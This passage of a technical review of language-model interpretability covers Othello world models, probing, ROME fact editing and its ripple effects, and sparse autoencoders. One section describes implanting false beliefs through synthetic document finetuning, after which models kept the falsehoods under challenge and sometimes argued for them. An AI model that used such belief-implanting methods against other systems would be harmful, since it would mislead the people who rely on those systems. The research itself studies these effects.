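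More recent work has reached conflicting conclusions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar board features, and that a method that needs no labelled examples could match these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. The similarity makes it unlikely that the board features are peculiar to one network. But similar models trained on the same games might also learn similar local rules, so it is less clear whether the result distinguishes between the two readings.

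*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information, on the grounds that it will treat two situations alike if its world model doesn't distinguish them. The Othello models tended to treat boards alike when they had the same legal next moves. A network trained only to predict the next move gains little from telling such boards apart. It also doesn't need to keep track of the board between moves, because its input always includes every move played so far. This raises the disjunction problem again, since the network's internal state might stand for the board or for the facts about the board that determine which moves are legal now.

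### Different routes to the same position

A high score on legal moves is poor evidence that a model represents the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

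They propose two tests based on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. It says that some sequence of moves can tell any two different states apart, though the sequence may have to be long. The compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same board and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two lists that lead to different boards and measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of the continuations the network allows after only one list that really are legal on only that list's board. Recall is the share of the continuations separating the two boards that the network finds. A perfect network would score 1 on every measure.

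| Othello network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games, which Nanda's team studied, passes the test almost perfectly, so whatever rules it uses form a consistent game. The network trained on championship games fails, even though its predictions are usually legal and Li's non-linear probe read more than 90% of its squares correctly. The probe's error rate of 9.4% still means about six wrong squares per board.

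The compression test is a little unfair to the championship network. It counts a continuation as allowed only if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%, and the network fails if even one continuation is allowed after one list but not the other. But the earlier moves may reveal how strong the players are, so treating the two lists differently can help a network predict what human players will do.

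A second experiment is harder to explain away. Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games but occasionally replaced its chosen move with another legal one. When they replaced 1% of moves, the share of the championship network's games that stayed legal fell from 100% to 66%. If the games ran to about 60 moves, only about 45% of them would have contained a replacement, so most games with a replacement must have included an illegal move. When they replaced 10% of moves, only 5% of its games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the other network's.

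The random set was almost 180 times as large as the expert set, so the comparison doesn't establish that random games teach the rules and expert games don't.

The same team trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. For the network trained on shortest routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the compression score was only 0.10. For one trained on random journeys, the probe was right 99% of the time and the compression score was 0.50. The street map the team reconstructed from that network's directions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. So a network can accurately encode the current location without having a consistent map.

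### How powerful may a decoder be?

The moves of an Othello game determine the board. If an untrained network's activations preserve the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out every square from the moves. Its accuracy would then not show that the network itself represents the board. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and, as Li's team did, compare their results with those from an untrained network.

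*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions don't entirely avoid this problem, even though the network itself has to produce the changed output. The paper challenges causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

One of their tasks is the one GPT-2 small performed with Mary and John, naming the person who receives something. A simple algorithm for this uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers train a reversible "alignment map" that translates the network's activations into new coordinates, and they reserve some of these for the variable. They replace the reserved coordinates with their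 values from a different text, translate back into activations and let the network finish. The score is how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's after the same replacement.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm, provided that:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network loses no information.
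3. In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because every input has its own point in activation space, the map can treat each input separately. Because some point produces each output, the map can send each replacement to a point that gives the answer the algorithm requires. The map is in effect an enormous lookup table, so we learn nothing from the match about how the network works.

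The second and third assumptions can fail in real networks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, but the experiments suggest that it can find one easily. With complicated maps, untrained language models scored 100% on the task about names, although they can't do the task themselves. These models don't meet the fifth assumption, so the map must have been doing the task. A model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map scored almost perfectly from the beginning. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

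The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, and the method would miss anything a network encodes in another way. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. Researchers facing the same problem with probes have suggested measuring how much a decoder can memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, or counting how much information it takes to specify it. Another option is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used names absent from the map's training, its score was low, as one would expect of a lookup table. They know of no principled way to choose among these restrictions and recommend deciding case by case.

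The evidence from Othello-GPT holds up fairly well against this criticism. Nanda's edits add one fixed direction for each change to a square, which leaves little room for a lookup table, and Li's non-linear probe had little success with an untrained network. However, the choice of vocabulary also adds decoding power. Colour is non-linear in m and t, but a researcher who can redefine the property at will can make almost anything linear. "Mine" and "yours" are acceptable because, unlike a property invented only to make a probe succeed, they are simple, they follow from the rules of the game, and they led to the correct prediction that adding a direction would change the moves.

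Even a successful intervention is usually consistent with more than one explanation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence of this kind identifies a class of explanations that the experiments so far can't distinguish. They compare these explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Editing a single square can't distinguish a general procedure for Othello from a large enough set of local rules, because both would predict the same moves on the altered board. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to work out the local rules, find positions where they give the wrong board, and check whether the network makes the same mistakes.

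## Editing a single fact in a language model

The edits to Othello-GPT changed a temporary state, the disc on one square of an unfinished game. Language models also store lasting information. GPT-J, an openly released model with 6 billion parameters, continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" whatever it was processing a moment earlier, so the information must be somewhere in its weights. Ramsey and colleagues found no separate trace of any fact in the weights of their small network. But Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, claimed to have found where much larger networks store such facts. They also introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for changing one fact at a time. Researchers have since built stronger editors, but ROME is simple enough to follow step by step, and most of the later disputes began with it.

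### Looking for the fact

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each one. In every layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP processes each token's vector by itself. Both add their results to the vector, so it accumulates information from layer to layer.

To find the states that matter for a fact, Meng's team used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same sentence:

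1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" normally, and the researchers record every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model loses track of which building the sentence is about, and "Paris" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded state, at one token in one layer. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that state was carrying information the answer depends on.

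The third run has to be repeated for every token and layer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed 6.6 points at their peak, compared with 1.6 for attention.

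Meng and his co-authors inferred that MLPs in the middle layers detect the subject and output stored information about it, and that attention later carries the relevant part to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

### Changing one matrix

An MLP contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple non-linear step, turns a token's vector into a longer list of activities, which Meng's team treats as a key. The second, W, turns the key k into the MLP's output, the value v = Wk. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the subject and the value contains properties of the tower. Changing the tower's location to Rome in the model therefore requires a key for the tower, k\*, and a new value, v\*.

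To get k\*, the researchers have the model generate 50 short random texts, add "Eiffel Tower" to the end of each, and average the keys. To get v\*, they search for an output that would make the model continue with "Rome" if the MLP produced it at that point. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower. They then replace W with a new matrix Ŵ:

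Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Λ is a column of numbers pointing from the old value towards the new one, and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ is a row of numbers. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose columns are all multiples of one another, called a rank-one matrix. For any key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. If k is the tower's key, k\*, this number cancels the denominator of Λ, and the output is exactly v\*. For other keys, this number should be close to 0.

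The matrix C makes that more likely. It records how the keys for ordinary text overlap, and Meng's team estimated it from Wikipedia. In the two-weight network, the weights (0, 1) had to change so that the input (1, 0) gave 1 and (1, 1) still gave 1, which required knowledge of the other fact. C supplies that knowledge. Calculating C from those two inputs makes C⁻¹k\* equal to (1, −1) and Λ equal to 1, so the new weights are (1, 0), which give 1 for both inputs. When a layer has more keys than dimensions, no edit can protect all the other facts perfectly, and the formula minimizes the total squared error.

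According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one pattern of such a change can also reveal which layer someone has edited.

### What the edited model does

On their project page, Meng and colleagues show how GPT-J responds after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It continues a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the tower as if the tower were in Rome, and it suggests places in Rome when the prompt is about nearby sights. They argue that the edit changed the model's knowledge, because learning only to repeat a sentence would not change its responses to prompts like these.

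They tested this on thousands of false statements from a dataset they built, CounterFact. These are the results for GPT-J:

| | New answer preferred | Preferred in paraphrases | Old answer kept for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The last column covers subjects whose old answer is still true, such as other landmarks in Paris. Fine-tuning (further training on the new statement) also changed the answer for most of these subjects, whereas ROME changed it for almost none. But the scoring is lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one.

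*But is it really in Rome?*, a blog post reporting informal tests, describes a much narrower change. The edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome worked when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt was about Rome instead, the model mentioned the Colosseum, and when it was about Paris, the model still mentioned the tower. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model answered English if the prompt named her but French if it identified her by one of her films. An edit to where cheese comes from changed the model's answers for some individual cheeses but not for "fromage".

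Much of this follows from the method, since ROME attaches the new value to the key for "Eiffel Tower", and a prompt about the sights of Rome produces other keys. Meng's team acknowledged that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with the two names reversed, so changing both takes two edits. The effect on the cheeses fits a hypothesis in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) that side effects spread to whatever is close to the edited item in the model's internal space, whether or not it is logically related. In the formula, the size of the edit's effect on another subject depends on how much that subject's key overlaps with C⁻¹k\*.

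### The best place to edit

Meng and colleagues also treated the success of their edits as confirmation that they had found where the facts were stored. Averaged over many facts, both the tracing effects and the quality of the edits peaked in the middle layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to an individual fact also work best in the layers where its tracing effects are strongest.

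"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows. ROME and a successor, MEMIT, edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits to layer 6 were no more successful for the facts that tracing placed there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The layer that ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

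Tracing added little predictive power even when editing success left more variation to explain. Its weak results with ROME could reflect a ceiling effect, since ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and his co-authors repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, which should depend on the fact's location if any task does. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much of it unexplained, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

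Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact because one layer can override what others contribute. Suppose layer 17 adds 5 points to the score for "Paris" and no other layer adds anything. If an edit makes layer 6 add 10 points for "Rome", the answer will change, although layer 17 still adds its 5 points for "Paris". Real layers also react to what earlier layers have added, which makes the effect of an edit harder to predict. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can control the answer, but it isn't evidence that the old fact was in that layer or that it has gone.

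Causal tracing may still correctly identify which states carry the information during a normal run. It also identified the last token of the subject's name as important, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. Hase's team concludes that success at tracing or editing can't validate the other, because the two are used to answer different questions. Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, applies ROME at a software library's default layer.

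### Prince's new brother

If someone believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, they should also believe that it is in Italy, and their beliefs about its height shouldn't change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of such consequences, RippleEdits. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of question then test the model:

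| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition, forwards | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition, backwards | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Another name | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Nicholas Carminowe |
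| Preservation | Which sibling of Prince is not Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Cohen's team counted only successful edits, and only questions that relied on facts the model had recalled correctly before the edit. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. Accuracy on alternative names was at least 86.8% in every setting. Consequences were harder to update for popular subjects. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

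Accuracy on other relations was 37.6%, the most surprising of the figures. These are questions such as who Prince's mother is, which the model could answer before the edit and should still have answered correctly afterward. CounterFact missed this damage because it tests for side effects on other subjects. A likely cause is that the key represents only the subject. As *But is it really in Rome?* points out, the model has to retrieve what it knows about a subject before it has read which property the sentence is about. After the edit, it retrieves the new value for every sentence that begins with "Prince", whether the sentence is about his siblings or his mother. ROME penalizes changes in the model's predictions after "Prince is a", but this can only partly compensate.

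Many of the failed edits did not simply leave the old belief in place. In a sample of 200 failures of ROME on GPT-2 XL, the model gave its original answer in 27%, avoided answering in 31%, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in 42%.

The models could often draw the right conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt instead of the weights. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, accuracy was 29 points higher than with ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. Whatever process does the reasoning can use a fact in the prompt, but a fact written into one matrix is retrieved only when the subject's name appears.

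Later editing methods have improved more in how many facts they can change than in how well the model handles the consequences of each change. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, ROME could make only about ten edits before the model's performance suffered, while MEMIT, which spreads each change over five or six layers, can make thousands. RippleEdits is still used to test the consequences. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Between 18 and 99 of the 100 attempted edits worked, depending on the condition. On the consequences, the masked diffusion models scored within or above the range of two left-to-right models, but each score comes from a different set of successful edits, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of model takes in a new fact more fully.

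### Facts implanted by further training

Another approach is to train a model on a large amount of text in which the new fact is true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this with two alternatives, mostly on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Others ranged from plausible recent news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

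The researchers tried three ways of implanting each claim. The first was a persuasive system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, a leading descendant of ROME, which they used to make a separate edit for each part of a detailed story supporting the claim. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trained the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true.

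The tests were closer to real use than the one-line completions in CounterFact. For the claim about cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models given either the prompt or the documents usually acted on the false temperature. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often establishing one part of the false story without the rest.

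Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models, either by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, but the models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model. In a reasoning model trained the same way, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference.

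The internal evidence was less clear. Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims were implanted by prompting or with documents. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the team trained probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible claims implanted with documents. This doesn't show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probes detected. One of the probes seems to have relied partly on how "normal" a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

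Unlike a single edit, the documents described a whole world, including some of the claim's implications, so the model may have read some of what it seemed to infer. Slocum's team found that the variety of the documents was a main reason the claims generalised so well. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model also tended to mention the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

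### An edited answer and an edited belief

An edit has changed a model's answer if the model gives the new answer to the question and to paraphrases of it. If the edit has changed a belief, the model should also use the new fact when nobody mentions it, draw conclusions from it, and give up what conflicts with it while keeping what doesn't. Nobody achieves this perfectly, and for some edits it isn't clear what a perfect result would be. For example, an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't specify whether someone moved it there or Gustave Eiffel built it there, or what now stands on its old site in Paris. The detailed stories in Slocum's experiments partly served to settle such questions in advance.

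By this standard ROME changes more than an answer, since its effects reach new wordings and topics such as travel from Berlin, but it falls well short of changing a belief. It changes the link from a name to a bundle of properties. An edit can cover only part of a fact, because the link from Rome back to the tower stays as it was. It can also affect other facts, as when an edit to Prince's siblings makes the model less accurate about his mother. These links therefore don't match whole propositions, which is what propositional modularity, the assumption that beliefs can come and go one at a time, requires.

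Even the separateness of the new link is weak evidence about how the model stored the old one, because ROME is designed to write its change into one matrix as a single rank-one item. A model learns facts in training from many documents with different wordings, and Hase's results leave open how many layers each fact occupies. After the edit, the model still places the tower in Paris when the prompt starts from Paris, which suggests that the original knowledge was in several places and that ROME covered up only some of it.

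In Slocum's experiments, the implanted facts that behaved most like beliefs were the ones that came with thousands of varied documents, each supporting the claim in a different way. This also makes it more plausible that what we call one belief in a language model is a large group of dispositions that are usually consistent because the training text was consistent. Researchers can still change such a group, as Slocum's team did when it changed how a model handles baking temperatures. The dispositions can also conflict. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage stating it.

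## Sparse autoencoder features: listing what a model represents

Researchers have to choose a fact before they can change it with ROME, and a property before they can train a probe to detect it, so neither method helps them find representations that nobody has thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of directions, called features, from a large sample of a network's activations, without anyone choosing in advance what to look for. It can rebuild the activations from these features, and researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. If a long enough list included everything a model represents, with one feature for each thing, it would be easy to say whether the model's representations are discrete.

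### More features than dimensions

A layer with 4,096 units can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to distinguish far more things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Under this hypothesis, networks encode many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

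A space with many dimensions has plenty of nearly perpendicular directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular directions to −1 for opposite ones. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero.

A layer with two units shows how superposition works and when it fails. Suppose it has to encode three features, A, B and C, in directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network multiplies the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, adds the results, and treats any negative total as 0.

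| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5, so 0 | −0.5, so 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1, so 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, every reading is right. When two are present, both show up at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out as if none were there. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This is plausible for language, since specific subjects such as icebergs, Othello or the French past tense come up in few sentences.

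Superposition would also explain why single units in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. In the example, the first unit's activity depends on all three features. But Barez and colleagues point out that this mixing can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own, and that SAEs can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. They regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis not yet established.

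### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be a layer's activations for one token. An SAE with n features, where n is usually much larger than the number of units in the layer, is a small network with two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with 0. This gives n strengths, one per feature, and a feature is active if its strength is above 0. The decoder then turns the strengths back into activations. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. Each feature's direction is a column of W_dec.

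Training adjusts both steps to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the strengths, weighted by λ. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and the list would explain nothing.

The penalty uses the sum of the strengths as a substitute for the number of active features, because a count changes only in jumps and the training procedure can't use it to determine which way to adjust the weights. Researchers also fix the length of every feature's direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise halve the penalty by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions. Even so, the penalty pushes strengths below their proper values. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths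 for each token.

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common. Often they have a language model write an explanation of the feature, then score the explanation by how well it predicts which other texts will activate the feature.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known SAE feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The feature was active when the model received text in any language that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, or a picture of the bridge. The researchers then held the feature at ten times its highest recorded strength. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.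 Anthropic let the public use the altered model for a day, and it brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything.

By Yetman's standards, this is good evidence of a representation. The feature carries information about the bridge, and turning it up changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the supposed content. However, setting the feature to ten times its maximum puts the model in a state it never enters by itself. Hase's team also found, with edited facts, that being able to control an answer from some point in a network is weak evidence about what normally happens there. The demonstration also covers only one feature out of millions.

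### The strong feature hypothesis

Under the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode many properties as directions in activation space. Under the strong form, they encode everything that matters this way, so a layer's activations are approximately a sum of feature directions.

In 2024 Lewis Smith argued that much of the research on SAEs implicitly relied on both the strong form and a second assumption, monosemanticity. Monosemanticity says that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand without studying the rest of the network. He called the combination the strong feature hypothesis. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of features completely describes a network. Smith, who worked on SAEs himself, suspected that few of his colleagues would defend the hypothesis if it were stated outright, but he thought that some of their plans, such as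 certifying a model from a list of its features, made sense only if it was true.

The two assumptions are independent. A network could compute entirely with directions that mean nothing to people, or it could have understandable items in some format other than directions.

Smith's regress objection, that an item for a concept can't explain how the item itself understands the concept, counts mainly against monosemanticity. So does his example of a loop counter, which a program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. A counter in a network would have a definite job and might well have its own direction. But the texts that activated it might have nothing in common except that the network needed to repeat something, so a researcher who read them would find no pattern. To understand the counter, the researcher would have to understand the procedure it belongs to. Smith didn't claim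 to have found a counter like this, but he did report a milder case in small language models. Some features that tracked, in one circuit, whether a noun was singular or plural seemed to stand for something narrower when judged by the texts that activated them most.

Smith's objection to the strong linear hypothesis uses AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a long search found that the positions following A were better on average. Some state must record that it chose A, but Smith argues that the reasons for the choice may be tacit, meaning that no part of the system smaller than the whole represents them.

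The example is open to dispute, because AlphaZero's search keeps a running score for each continuation it considers. Its reasons are therefore arguably explicit but scattered over thousands of records, and those records are outside the network. Smith admits he would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and offers AlphaZero only as proof that a system can act on something without having a single item that represents it. The example does prove that a full list of the network's features could leave out the reason for a move.

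The last objection is about the method. Imagine a network that represents coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes, all at right angles. It has six features. An SAE with room for nine could instead learn one for each combination, such as "blue square". Suppose the network encodes a blue square by adding the blue direction and the square direction, each at strength 1. The two possible lists then give these results:

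| List | Active features | Sum of strengths | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | Blue (1), square (1) | 2 | 0 |
| Nine features | Blue square (1.41) | 1.41 | 0 |

The strength in the second row is √2 because two directions of length 1 at right angles add up to a vector of that length. Both lists rebuild the activations perfectly, but the nine-feature list has the smaller penalty, so training will favor it even though the network works with six. With an even longer list, an SAE could in principle store one item for every activation it had encountered. Smith compares this to a man in a Jorge Luis Borges story who has a perfect memory and gives every number its own name, and so no longer has a number system.

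In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he had been too cautious and should have said in the title that the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. He thought far fewer researchers believed it by then. He still considered SAEs useful for exploring a network, and he still defended the weak linear hypothesis, arguing that researchers can often find clear examples of properties that networks encode as directions.

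Barez and colleagues agree that the weak form has good support. Linear probes work on a wide range of models and properties, and adding a single direction can predictably change behaviour, such as whether a model refuses requests. They add that a direction can control refusal without being the only state that represents it. The weak form is also a modest claim, since a few hundred linear properties would satisfy it even if most of the network remained unexplained.

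### Do larger lists converge?

If a network has one true set of features, SAEs should get closer to it as they get larger. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't divide into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight SAEs that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features and were trained on the same layer of the smallest GPT-2.

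One test of completeness adds features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. The reconstruction should improve if a feature adds information the smaller SAE lacks, and get worse if the smaller SAE already has that information, because it is then counted twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE mostly improved the reconstruction. The 1,536-feature SAE had 657 such features when compared with the 768-feature one. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activated this feature, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's.

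This shows that small SAEs miss things, as one would expect if there were a canonical list of features. The other test is harder to reconcile with such a list. Leask's team trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, to rebuild the 49,152 directions in a large SAE. It used an average of four features for each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the second one. Longer lists therefore seem to contain many compounds of the items on shorter lists, as one would expect from the coloured shapes.

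But the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so the labelled parts don't fully account for an Einstein feature. The test also doesn't show whether the network uses the whole feature or its parts. The network might have a state for Einstein that later layers use as a unit, and that state could still lie close to the directions for "scientist" and "German" because the topics are related. Settling this would require changing the parts and the whole separately and comparing the effects.

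Absorption also makes individual features unreliable as evidence about what a model represents. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. A researcher who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the word's first letter isn't represented, even though the model's activations contain that information.

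### Do two runs find the same features?

The remaining criterion is uniqueness. An SAE starts training with random weights, and if it finds features the network really has, those starting weights shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the initial weights.

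They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each feature has an encoder direction, which affects when it becomes active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They did the pairing once with each kind of direction, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

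The features without a partner weren't all noise. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, related to characters embedded in longer words. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

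*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but about 52% of features reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% reappeared at most 5% of the time.

The gap between 30% and 75% looks like a contradiction, but the studies measured different things:

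| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of one MLP | The running total that all layers add to |
| Features per SAE | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| What counts as a match | Similar encoder and decoder directions, with the same partner for both | Similar decoder direction |
| Result | 30% shared | 0.75 average reappearance |

The two results are the same kind of average, since a mean reappearance rate of 0.75 means that another SAE will contain a match for about three-quarters of the features. But two features that add the same direction while responding to different texts would count as a match only in Gerasimov's study. The number of features probably matters too, because Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs of the same model share a smaller fraction of their features. We can't tell from these figures how much each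 difference contributes to the gap.

Even within one model, the rate depends heavily on the SAE's design. When Gerasimov's team replaced TopK SAEs with ones that use the penalty described above, with about the same number of features active at a time, the stable share rose from 52% to 81% and the unstable share fell from about 10% to 0.3%. However, the new SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

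### What the unstable features do

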